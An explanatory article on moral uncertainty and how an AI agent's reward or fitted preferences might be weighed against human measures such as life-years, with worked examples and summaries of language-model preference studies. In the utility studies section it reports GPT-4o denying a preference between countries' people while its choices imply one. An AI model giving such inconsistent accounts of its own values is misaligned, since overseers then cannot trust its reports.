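# Comparing an AI agent's own valuation with human measures of value under moral uncertainty

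## Moral uncertainty, credence and choiceworthiness

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what is right or valuable, rather than about matters of fact. Philosophers who study it ask how an agent should act when unsure which moral theory is correct. The question also arises for AI. An AI agent ranks its options by its own valuation, such as a reward its designers specified, while people judge the same options by other measures, such as lives saved or what they would pay for a result. Anyone who wants the agent to take account of both, or of several rival moral theories, has to decide how much a difference on one measure counts against a difference on another. Many of the concepts and methods for making this comparison come from the philosophy of moral uncertainty.

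*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) uses an example to distinguish empirical uncertainty from moral uncertainty. Alice has £20. She can eat at a pleasant restaurant, or she can pay for four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. If she doubts that the nets will work, her uncertainty is empirical, and better evidence about bed nets would reduce it. Even if she knew exactly what the money would do, she could still be morally uncertain about whether she is obliged to give it, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, and no further fact about bed nets would settle that.

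Most people should probably be in Alice's position about many moral questions, because thoughtful and well-read people disagree about them. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, adds that many societies once accepted slavery and the exposure of infants, and that some present convictions will probably look as bad to later generations. MacAskill and colleagues also cite psychological research on overconfidence, in which people who claim to be 98% certain are wrong about 30% of the time. Those experiments used factual questions with answers that the researchers could check, so extending the finding to ethics is an inference, though a reasonable one.

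### Theories, credences and scales

In this literature, a moral theory is anything that ranks an agent's options by the strength of the reasons for choosing them. It may be a complete system, such as utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being. It may also be a single claim, such as that killing is no worse than letting die. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, all things considered, if that theory is true. An agent's credence in a theory is the agent's degree of belief that the theory is true, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. The agent's credences in all the theories under consideration sum to 1.

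Some theories only rank options on an ordinal scale, while others also determine how far apart the options are. MacAskill and colleagues suggest Kant's ethics as an example of an ordinal theory, on which murder is less choiceworthy than lying, and lying is less choiceworthy than failing to help someone in need. They think it makes no sense to ask which of these two gaps is larger. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 represent such a ranking just as well as 1, 50 and 51 do, because changing the numbers without changing their order leaves the theory the same.

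An interval scale also gives meaning to the relative size of differences. In Celsius, for example, the rise from 20° to 40° is twice the rise from 10° to 20°, and this remains true in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 36 and 18 degrees. But 20°C is not "twice as hot" as 10°C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68° and 50°. The zero and the size of the degree are conventions. Likewise, if a function CW represents a theory's choiceworthiness on an interval scale, then so does k × CW + c, for any positive number k and any number c.

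A ratio scale also has a natural zero, as mass does, and only its unit is conventional. Multiplying choiceworthiness by a constant (k × CW) is therefore allowed, but adding a constant is not. For example, a four-kilogram object has twice the mass of a two-kilogram object in any unit.

One way to derive an interval scale for a moral theory is from how it ranks gambles. Suppose that, on some version of utilitarianism, saving one person for certain is as choiceworthy as a gamble with a 50% chance of saving two other people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Then the difference in choiceworthiness between saving nobody and saving one person must equal the difference between saving one and saving two. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a ranking of gambles satisfies certain consistency conditions (the axioms of expected utility theory), an interval scale can represent it. Many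 theories that stay close to common-sense morality violate those conditions, so this method does not work for them.

### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

The best-known rule for acting under moral uncertainty copies the standard rule for acting under empirical uncertainty, which is to weight the value of each possible result by its probability and add up. MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, the doctoral thesis behind much of the later book, writes the expected choiceworthiness of an option A as a sum over the n theories in which the agent has some credence:

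EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + … + C(Tₙ) × CWₙ(A)

Here C(T₁) is the agent's credence in the first theory and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A on that theory. The agent should choose an option with the highest total. The zero point of each theory makes no difference, because adding 100 to every score on one theory raises the totals of all the options equally. An interval scale is therefore enough. The size of the unit matters, however. Two theories usually have no common unit, so the agent can apply the rule directly only where it can assume or establish one.

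MacAskill and colleagues give a case in which the assumption is natural. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two patients about to die of the same condition: Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. The whole vial would either save Anne but leave her disabled, at a welfare level of 50, or restore Charlotte to full health, at 100. If Susan splits the vial, each patient survives at 49. Susan is certain that welfare adds up, but she gives credence 0.5 to the view that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and 0.5 to the view that it counts as much as human welfare. Anne's welfare counts equally on both views, so one point of it can serve as the common unit.

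| Option | Chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing | Chimpanzee welfare counts fully | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the vial | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the vial is slightly wrong on either view, since another option scores a little higher on each. But it has by far the highest expected choiceworthiness, because it scores only one or two points below the best option, whereas backing the wrong view scores 50 below. By the same arithmetic, splitting is best whenever Susan's credence that chimpanzee welfare counts fully is between about 2% and 96%, not only when her credence is evenly divided.

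MacAskill and colleagues argue that moral doubt can be treated like doubt about facts, so we can assign a probability to utilitarianism being correct even if all moral truths are necessary. They compare this to a bet on mathematics. The thousandth digit of π could not have been different, but someone who has not worked it out should still be willing to pay about 10 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the digit is a 7.

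MacAskill and colleagues also imagine a diner who is certain that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience, a factual question, or about what makes something a person, a moral one. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she would have to find out which kind she had before deciding what to order, which does seem absurd. The argument shows that the two kinds of uncertainty should be treated the same way, but not that either should be handled with a simple weighted average. MacAskill and colleagues accept that if a rational agent may give extra weight to bad outcomes when it is uncertain about facts, as the philosopher Lara Buchak argues, then it may do the same when it is uncertain about morality.

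### My Favourite Theory

A much simpler rule, usually called My Favourite Theory, is to act on whichever theory one finds most credible. As Gustafsson (2022) defines it in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, an option is a conscientious choice if and only if it is permitted by a theory in which the agent has at least as much credence as in any other. Gustafsson remarks that many people behave this way, calling themselves Kantians or utilitarians and trying to live accordingly.

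The standard objection is that the rule ignores how much is at stake. Gustafsson illustrates it with two options, up and down. On theory T₁, going up is worth 5 and going down 4. On theory T₂, going up is worth 1 and going down 4. The agent's credence is 0.6 in T₁ and 0.4 in T₂. My Favourite Theory selects up, which compared with down gains one unit if T₁ is true and loses three if T₂ is true. If both theories use the same units, the expected choiceworthiness of up is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, against 4 for down. Up would have the higher expected choiceworthiness only if the agent's credence in T₁ were above 0.75. In Susan's case, My Favourite Theory never selects the split vial, whatever her credences.

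Defenders of the rule reply, with some force, that the objection assumes T₁ and T₂ share a common unit. If nothing makes three units on T₂ larger than one unit on T₁, the rule doesn't neglect larger stakes. Much of the rule's appeal is that it doesn't need such comparisons.

My Favourite Theory has another difficulty, which does not depend on units. Suppose that Sophie has credence 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a theory that forbids killing one person to save ten. Under My Favourite Theory, she should kill the one. She then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and divides her 0.6 equally between them. The theory that forbids the killing now has her highest credence, so she should not kill, although nothing relevant to the choice has changed.

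In 2014 Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who then defended My Favourite Theory, proposed counting two theories as one only if the agent is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues reply with an agent whose credence is 2% in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Under the rule, this agent must follow utilitarianism even if the option it recommends is wrong according to all 98 versions. Gustafsson answers that anyone who finds this absurd must think that the 98 versions belong together, in which case the rule can group them too. This reply is fair, but a defender of the rule must still explain which theories belong together. Gustafsson has since given up the rule for a different reason. Over a series of choices, it can lead an agent to follow a plan that is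 worse in expectation on every theory in which the agent has any credence.

### Theories as voters

Many of the methods for acting under moral uncertainty come from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many individuals' preferences into one collective ranking. In the analogy, moral theories replace individuals and choiceworthiness replaces individual utility. Credences become voting weights, so a theory with credence 0.3 has three times the votes of a theory with credence 0.1. Maximising expected choiceworthiness then corresponds to weighted utilitarianism, which ranks options by the weighted sum of individual utilities. Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) began the systematic study of which collective rules remain available when utilities are only ordinal or can't be compared between people. Results of that kind carry over to theories whose choiceworthiness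 is ordinal or lacks a common unit.

The analogy already helps where theories yield nothing more than rankings. In an example that MacAskill and colleagues use, Julia, a judge, is very confident that the defendant, Smith, is innocent of murder, but a crowd outside will riot and kill several people if she acquits him. She can convict, order a retrial or acquit. The retrial would end in acquittal at a later date, when a riot is much less likely. Her credences and the rankings on each theory are:

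| Theory | Credence | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| A form of utilitarianism | 35% | convict, retrial, acquit |
| A form of common-sense morality | 34% | retrial, acquit, convict |
| A theory based on duties | 31% | acquit, retrial, convict |

My Favourite Theory selects conviction, as does the closely related My Favourite Option, which selects the option most likely to be right. Yet Julia is certain that the retrial is at least second best. In head-to-head votes, the retrial beats conviction by 65% to 35% and acquittal by 69% to 31%. It also wins under the Borda count, a voting method that gives an option one point for each rival ranked below it. Weighted by credence, the retrial gets 1.34 points, acquittal 0.96 and conviction 0.70.

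MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda count for ordinal theories, which only rank options, but acknowledge that the result can depend on how finely one divides the options. The analogy between moral theories and voters is also imperfect. Social choice theorists normally assume that all voters supply the same kind of information, whereas one agent may have credence in both an ordinal theory and several interval-scale theories.

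### The externalist objection

Supporters of My Favourite Theory agree that an agent's moral beliefs bear on what it should do. Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson deny this, a position often called externalism. On their view, what one ought to do depends on which moral theory is true, so a person who acts wrongly on a sincere but false moral belief has still done what she ought not to do. Weatherson adds that a good person cares about things like helping the needy and keeping promises, and that caring about rightness as such is a kind of fetish. The main reply from MacAskill and colleagues is that "ought" has two senses, as Susan's case shows. She knows that splitting the vial is wrong on both of the views she takes seriously, yet splitting it is the sensible thing to do. If "ought" had only one sense, concluding that she ought to split it would give her reason to revise her credence in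 those views, but it doesn't. As for fetishism, a person can care both about the needy and about whether she is acting rightly. The reply shows that there is a real question about how a conscientious agent should handle moral doubt. It does not refute, and does not need to refute, the claim that the true theory alone settles what is right. MacAskill observed in 2014 that the two camps were partly discussing different things, since those who thought moral uncertainty matters had in mind a requirement of rationality and their critics a requirement of morality.

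### History

Catholic theologians debated a version of the problem for centuries, asking what a person should do when the Church's authorities disagreed on a moral question. Bartolomé de Medina wrote on it in 1577, Blaise Pascal in 1657 and Alphonsus Liguori in 1755. The modern discussion seems to begin with a 1977 article by Ted Lockhart, whose *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000) was the first modern book on the subject. Lockhart named My Favourite Theory and proposed a version of the expectation rule in opposition to it.

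In "Rejecting Ethical Deflationism" (2006), Jacob Ross argued that values must be comparable across theories, because otherwise most choices would have no rational basis. Andrew Sepielli, in papers from 2009 and a 2010 thesis, defended weighing theories against one another as a matter of rationality. He also addressed the threat of a regress, in which a person is unsure how to deal with moral uncertainty, then unsure how to deal with that uncertainty, and so on. MacAskill developed the analogy between moral uncertainty and voting in his thesis. By 2024 the subject had its own entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*.

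*Moral Uncertainty* (2020) bases the choice of decision rule on the information the moral theories provide, rejecting the assumption, common among earlier writers, that a single rule must cover every case or none. Where choiceworthiness has an interval scale and a common unit, it recommends maximising expected choiceworthiness. Where theories are merely ordinal, it uses the Borda count, and where they have interval scales but no common unit, it rescales each one before adding.

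## What an AI agent's own valuation is, and what it is compared with

Applying any of these rules to an AI agent requires knowing which valuation is the agent's own. The phrase "the agent's own valuation" may refer to the reward function used to train it, the value function it learned, a utility function that researchers have fitted to its choices, or the moral judgements it gives when asked, and these can conflict.

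### Four meanings of an agent's valuation

In reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, a reward function assigns a number to the agent's actions or their results. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that were followed by high reward. The reward function is part of the training set-up, and the finished agent may contain no copy of it. In situations that training did not cover, the agent may act in ways that would earn little reward.

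A value function is the agent's estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation. In the standard definition, the value of a situation s is

V(s) = the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a situation that leads to no reward today and 100 points tomorrow has a value of 90. The agent learns these estimates from limited experience, so they can be wrong, for example in a drought worse than any it met in training.

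Researchers construct a fitted utility function from outside, by offering a system many choices and finding numbers that predict what it picks. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did this for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that the model picks x over y is then

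P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should pick x about 84% of the time. To say that a model "prefers" x in this sense is only to say that it picks x more often.

A model's stated moral judgements are its answers to direct questions, such as whether all human lives have equal value. These answers can conflict with the utilities fitted to its choices between pairs of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues observe that OpenAI's GPT-4o may deny favouring the people of one country over those of another when asked outright, although its choices imply that it does. They also warn against equating a language model's values with the reward model that developers use to train it on human feedback.

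Reward functions and fitted utilities have interval scales, whereas stated judgements often supply only a ranking, or a verdict such as "wrong".

### The reservoir example

In an invented example, an AI agent schedules water from a reservoir. Its designers reward it for delivering water to contracted customers on time, but a nearby town is short of safe water. The agent can keep to the schedule, share some of the water with the town, divert all of it there, or dump it, which would help nobody. The external measure is the number of life-years each option protects, compared with keeping to the schedule.

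| Option | Reward (points) | Life-years protected |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 100 | 0 |
| Share | 80 | 6 |
| Divert | 0 | 10 |
| Dump | −900 | −1 |

Each valuation has a weight of one half. Both rank dumping last, but they rank the other three options in opposite orders. Moving from keep to share loses 20 points and protects six more life-years. Moving from share to divert loses another 80 points and protects only four more. Whether either move is worthwhile depends on how many points a life-year is worth, which the table does not specify.

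### External measures and their scales

Life-years are only one of the measures that people might use to judge the agent's options, and the measures differ in scale.

| External measure | Example for the reservoir | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Elicited preferences, from rankings | Residents put the options in order | Ordinal |
| Elicited preferences, from gambles | Residents choose between sharing for certain and a gamble on keeping or diverting | Interval, if their choices satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory |
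| Life-years | The years of life that an option protects | Ratio |
| Willingness to pay | The most that residents would pay to secure an option | Ratio |
| A moral theory's verdicts | How strongly a theory favours each option | Ordinal, interval or ratio, depending on the theory |

Measuring a quantity on a ratio scale does not automatically measure its value on one. Ten life-years are twice as much life as five, but they are twice as valuable only if every life-year counts equally, whoever receives it and however long that person would have lived anyway. Many people would reject that assumption. Willingness to pay has a similar problem. A rich resident may offer £500 for safe water and a poor one £50, although the poor resident needs it more. Using these amounts to compare how much each resident would benefit requires a judgement about what £1 is worth to each of them.

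### Three roles for an internal valuation

Even after the scales are settled, the meaning of the weight of one half in the reservoir example depends on why the agent's valuation is included in the decision.

The reward function may be an estimate of what people value. The designers may have rewarded punctual deliveries because they thought punctuality was a good sign that customers were well served. In that case, the weight reflects how reliable the estimate is, and it should fall if customers turn out not to mind late deliveries. The number of points that corresponds to a given benefit is then partly an empirical question, and an agent may be able to learn the answer from people. If some of the customers' reward points reflect the same health benefits as the life-years, adding the two totals counts those benefits twice.

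An internal valuation may instead be treated as a hypothesis about what is valuable, in which case its weight is a credence. There seems to be little reason to give the reservoir agent's reward function a credence of one half. The designers chose the points to produce useful behaviour, and they could do so without believing that punctual deliveries are all that matters. The agent's tendency to pursue reward is not evidence that reward is valuable either, just as a smoker's craving for cigarettes gives her no reason to assign credence to a moral theory on which smoking is the highest good.

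If the designers had moral reasons for the reward, such as the importance of keeping promises to customers, then the principle about promises deserves credence, and the reward function is at best a rough statement of what that principle implies. Sharing might not score 80 under that principle on a scale where keeping scores 100. The system's stated moral judgements have a better claim to credence than rewards do, since they at least concern what is right. How much credence they deserve depends on how reliable the system is as a moral reasoner.

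Finally, the valuation may represent the interests of the agent itself, as one of the parties affected by the decision. Its weight is then a share of consideration or influence, and the valuation doesn't have to be plausible as a theory of value. For example, a resident's wish for a working fountain counts for something even though no one would propose it as a theory of value. But a reward function can count in this way only if the system has interests and receiving reward is good for it. Even then, a weight of one half would be very generous, because it would count one system's interests as heavily as all the life-years at stake in the town.

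### AI systems as parties with interests

If an AI system did have welfare, weighing its interests would require interpersonal comparison, a judgement about whether one individual's loss is larger than another's gain. Among humans, similar bodies and reactions to pain give such judgements some support. An AI system might have neither, and its reports about its own welfare could be products of training.

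Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider digital minds whose claims to resources and influence would be stronger than any human's. The *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* explains that such minds might be "super-beneficiaries", much better than humans at turning resources into well-being, and might outnumber humans because people could create them far faster. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that Shulman and Bostrom appear to conflate one mind that outweighs a human with many minds that do so collectively.

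A rule that adds up welfare is sensitive to both a single super-beneficiary and large numbers of beneficiaries, while a rule that gives each party equal weight limits the super-beneficiary to one share but offers no protection against copying. In a town of 10,000 people, one AI system would have one share in 10,001. If its operator made 9,999 copies, the systems would hold half the total, and the operator could gain more influence by making more copies. Counting identical copies as one party would prevent this at first, but copies can diverge as they gain different experiences, and humans who agree with each other still get separate votes.

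### Whether language models have stable valuations

In any of these roles, a valuation is useful only if it stays fairly stable from one occasion to the next. A written reward function is stable, but a language model's preferences might not be. Mazeika and colleagues made the best-known case that these preferences are stable. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders and, in most experiments, repeated each question ten times. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Fitted utilities also predicted choices more accurately in larger models. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option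 with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues then derived exchange rates between lives. For each country X, they fitted the utility of saving N people with the curve

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

and calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. GPT-4o's choices implied that about ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan. Some caution is needed with such figures. If two countries have the same slope a, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a. A model that responds only weakly to the number of lives has a small a, so even a slight preference between countries will then produce an extreme exchange rate.

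*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested whether the ranking of countries came from forcing the model to choose. GPT-4o compared lives in 11 countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for 100% of the pairs.

The forced choices could still be meaningful despite this result. Mazeika and colleagues had noticed that models without a preference often answer "A" whichever option comes first. Averaging over both orders turns that habit into a 50–50 split, so a consistent tilt towards one country must have another source. The neutral answers may be closer to stated moral judgements, since developers have good reason to train a model to say that all lives matter equally. Neither experiment shows which pattern the model would follow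 if it had to allocate real aid.

Khan and colleagues also varied the format of 180 opinion-survey questions for five models, reversing the order of the answers or asking for a number instead of the full text. These changes often shifted a model's average answer by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between the human answers of different countries. But Mazeika and colleagues found that fitted utilities in two OpenAI models correlated strongly across seven languages and across changes of phrasing, punctuation and option labels. These findings are compatible because a model can rank saving lives well above receiving a kayak in every format and still shift its answers on closely balanced questions.

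The task a model is performing seems to matter more than the wording. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs drawn from 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script, or with no stated task. The overall rankings hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. In school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in video scripts and for none in the other contexts.

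Trhlik and colleagues also divided one fitted utility by the other for each pair of outcomes and compared the ratios across contexts. For the median pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. These ratios depend on which outcome is assigned a utility of zero, because adding the same constant to every utility changes the ratios but not the predicted choices. Trhlik and colleagues assigned zero to "no change", which is reasonable. The changes in rank do not depend on where zero is set, and neither do the exchange rates of Mazeika and colleagues, which match quantities of equal utility. Trhlik and colleagues could not tell whether a new context altered a model's preferences or only its prediction of what the user expected.

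A shift of this size could easily change a decision. Suppose a language model scheduled the reservoir's water and its choices implied that a life-year was worth 10 points of reward in one context and 24.7 in another. At the lower rate, the total scores are 100 for keep, 140 for share and 100 for divert. At the higher rate, they are 100, about 228 and 247, so divert replaces share as the best option. Some models also make inconsistent choices about time. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compares 30 models and finds that some change how often they pick the long-term option by more than 20 percentage points when the framing changes, while others barely change.

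A valuation can also be incoherent within a single context. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) reasoned that a model that prefers an outcome to an alternative should also prefer an improved version of that outcome to the same alternative. They built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome ordered from worst to best, and had models compare every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. On average across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the resulting curves never fell as the outcome improved. The models could tell which version was better, since they picked it 97.3% of the time when they compared two versions from the same ladder directly.

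The test is strict, since one different answer out of 20 can make a curve fail. Most curves rose almost steadily, and the models' preferences generally moved in the right direction. Even so, the results count against the claim by Mazeika and colleagues that coherence grows with scale. Within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, the medium-sized Mini passed more often than the full-sized model (54.1% against 41.3%). Ajayi and colleagues note that developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Letting the GPT-5.4 models reason before answering raised their scores by 17 to 33 percentage points, but reasoning lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%.

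Chawla, Thompson and Young propose in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) that some of this inconsistency comes from a mixture of several consistent rankings. They tested seven models on moral dilemmas, jokes and two kinds of factual question. In one dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Voting can produce the same kind of cycle even when every voter has a consistent ranking. Chawla and colleagues therefore describe a model as a "parliament of thoughts", in which different rankings may determine different answers.

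To rule out a single noisy ranking, they tested for strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, then A should beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Nearly all the models violated it by more than chance would explain. A single ranking must meet the condition if every outcome has the same amount of noise, but it can violate the condition if the variance differs between outcomes, as Mazeika and colleagues allow. Cycles like the one about the athlete are stronger evidence against a single ranking, because no choice of variances in their model can produce a true cycle.

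On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was 2.57 for human answers. But OLMo 3 7B had 4.86 when asked which of two US cities has more people, a question with a correct answer. At least some of the rankings therefore seem to reflect something other than competing values. To the extent that they do reflect values, there is a problem of how to combine a language model's rankings into one valuation before comparing it with an external one.

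A fitted utility may predict a model's choices without influencing what else the model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices by seven models. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. A panel of other language models judged the work without knowing the promised outcome. Work done for an outcome the model ranked highly beat work done for one it ranked low only 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better piece 76.8% of the time, so the judges could detect a difference in quality.

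The models may have treated the sponsor's promise as fiction, but they did not ignore it completely. Their work got worse when the sponsor promised to fund a harmful cause, with a win rate of 40.5% against work with no promised outcome. Developers probably trained the models to avoid such causes, whereas nobody had to train them to care about the outcomes in their own rankings. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a preference works as an incentive. This makes it harder to treat fitted utilities as a party's interests, because a ranking that does not affect effort is weak evidence that the system has anything at stake.

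## Why two valuations have no common unit by default

Even if a language model had a single, stable valuation and people had settled on life-years as the external measure, anyone combining the two would still have to decide how much of one counts as much as a given amount of the other. *The difficulty of cross-theoretical aggregation* (2015), from the economics blog Marginal Revolution, contrasts this problem with basketball statistics. Free throws and long-range shots both score points, so one figure can summarise a player's shooting. Someone with 6% credence in one moral theory, 13% in another and 27% in a third has no common unit for combining the theories' valuations.

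### The arbitrary-unit argument

Ittay Nissan-Rozen argued in *Against Moral Hedging* (2015) that comparisons of moral value between theories are meaningless. MacAskill and colleagues credit him with what they call the arbitrary-unit argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral theory is no more than a ranking of prospects by choiceworthiness, where a prospect is an option whose result may be uncertain, such as a gamble.
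2. If the ranking satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, numbers can represent it on an interval scale.
3. The ranking leaves the zero and the unit of those numbers open.
4. So nothing in two theories, taken separately, settles how a difference on one compares with a difference on the other.

The axioms are four consistency conditions:

- Completeness: for any two prospects, either one is better than the other or they are equally good.
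- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and some third prospect is better than a gamble, at the same odds, between B and that third prospect.

The reservoir example shows how to get the numbers from the ranking. For the agent's reward, we can set the value of "keep" at 1 and "divert" at 0. Sharing for certain earns 80 points, the same as an 80% chance of keeping to the schedule and a 20% chance of diverting everything, so "share" has a value of 0.8. On the life-years measure, if every life-year counts equally, "divert" gets 1, "keep" gets 0 and "share" gets 0.6. The end points are a convention, as on any interval scale, and 0 and 1,000 would work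 just as well.

Some facts stay the same under any such change. The step from share to divert is always four times as large as the step from keep to share on the reward, and always two-thirds as large on life-years. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* counts the order of the options and ratios of this kind as the non-arbitrary content of a choiceworthiness function. Neither valuation's non-arbitrary content includes whether losing 20 points is worse than losing six life-years. If the argument is sound, an agent could not settle that question by learning more, because there is no exchange rate to discover.

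Grilo (2025), in *Maximising expected utility follows from self-evident premises*, regards all four axioms as self-evident, but several familiar moral views conflict with them. Someone who thinks that liberty and welfare are sometimes incomparable rejects completeness. Someone who would refuse even a one-in-a-billion risk of killing an innocent person, whatever the benefit, rejects continuity. Independence is hard to reconcile with the view that giving a kidney to either of two patients is equally good but tossing a coin between them is better. The arbitrary-unit argument sets such views aside and considers theories that satisfy all four axioms, which still lack a common unit.

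Philosophers who accept the conclusion disagree about how widely it applies. James Hudson and Edward Gracely hold that theories are never comparable. John Broome thinks that most theories of value are incomparable, and infers that expected value theory can rarely help with uncertainty about value (quoted in Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*).

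Opponents argue that a theory is more than its ranking. MacAskill and colleagues point out that a moral theory usually also includes an account of why the ranking is correct, such as that an act is wrong because it reduces welfare or because it breaks a promise. They add that the argument seems to rule out too much. Susan, the doctor with one vial of medicine, could take for granted that her human patient's welfare matters equally on both of her views about chimpanzees. Yet those views are two separate rankings, so the argument would rule out that comparison too.

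The objection has some force, since two people could rank every prospect the same way for different reasons, and it would be odd to insist that they held the same theory. But including reasons in a theory does not automatically give it a unit. Someone who rejects the premise still has to explain which further facts about two theories make a comparison between them true, and the proposed explanations differ widely.

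### Rescaling a reward function

A reward function has the same freedom of scale. If designers multiply every reward by a positive number k, the sum becomes k × r₀ + γ × k × r₁ + …, which is k times the original. This holds for the expected total of every policy, meaning every rule for what to do in each situation, so the best policy remains the best. Adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best, because an agent that can prolong its task has a new reason to do so if it receives an extra point at every step.

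Rescaling rewards can make training faster or slower, because their size affects how much the system changes after each experience, but it does not change which behaviour is best. So designers can choose a convenient scale for an agent with a single reward function, and the choice has no moral significance.

The choice of unit matters once someone adds two valuations together. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, treat each moral theory's choiceworthiness function as a reward function and consider training an agent on the credence-weighted sum. They warn that if one theory's function is in "utils" and another's is in "micro-utils", the second theory will get undue weight because its numbers are a million times larger.

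A much smaller change reverses the decision about the reservoir. The table gives the weighted sums, with each valuation weighted one half, first with the reward in points and then in hundreds of points.

| Option | Reward in points | Reward in hundreds of points |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 50 | 0.5 |
| Share | 43 | 3.4 |
| Divert | 5 | 5 |
| Dump | −450.5 | −5 |

The keep option has the highest total if the reward is counted in points, but the divert option does if it is counted in hundreds of points. An agent trained on the reward alone would behave the same way in either case. Adding the raw numbers treats a life-year as worth one point, while counting the reward in hundreds treats a life-year as worth 100 points. The share option is best if a life-year is worth between 3⅓ and 20 points, and neither value is in that range.

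Equal weighting does not protect either valuation from a change of units. Counting the reward in hundreds of points has the same effect on the decision as counting it in single points and cutting its weight from one half to 1/101, or about 1%. A designer who gives the agent's reward and the town's health equal weight has therefore not specified how they trade off until the units are fixed.

### A unit that two theories seem to share

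A common unit might come from something that two theories value alike, and Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli have made suggestions along these lines. MacAskill and colleagues test the idea on utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which both rank outcomes by people's well-being, though prioritarianism gives extra weight to the worse off. On both theories, saving two people in identical circumstances is exactly twice as good as saving one, so the value of saving one life might serve as the common unit.

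The proposal fails in a numerical example. Annie and Betty will each live nine more years if they receive a drug. Suppose each year of life adds one unit of well-being. A utilitarian values a life at the number of years it contains, and one kind of prioritarian values it at the square root of that number. For the prioritarian, the value of saving Annie then depends on her age.

| Annie's age | Utilitarian value of nine more years | Prioritarian value of nine more years | Utilitarian units per prioritarian unit |
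|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25 − 16 = 9 | √25 − √16 = 1 | 9 |
| 64 | 73 − 64 = 9 | √73 − √64 ≈ 0.544 | about 16.5 |

MacAskill and colleagues round the prioritarian gain at 64 to 0.5 and so put the second rate at about 18. For a person aged a, the rate is √(a + 9) + √a, which is 3 for a newborn and rises with age, so no single rate makes the value of saving a life the same on both theories. The theories do share a ratio, two lives to one, which stays the same whatever unit each theory uses.

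The two rates describe a prioritarian in two ways. At 9 to 1, she agrees with the utilitarian about 16-year-olds and gives less weight to the old. At 16.5 to 1, she agrees about 64-year-olds and gives extra weight to the young. Both fit her ranking perfectly, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

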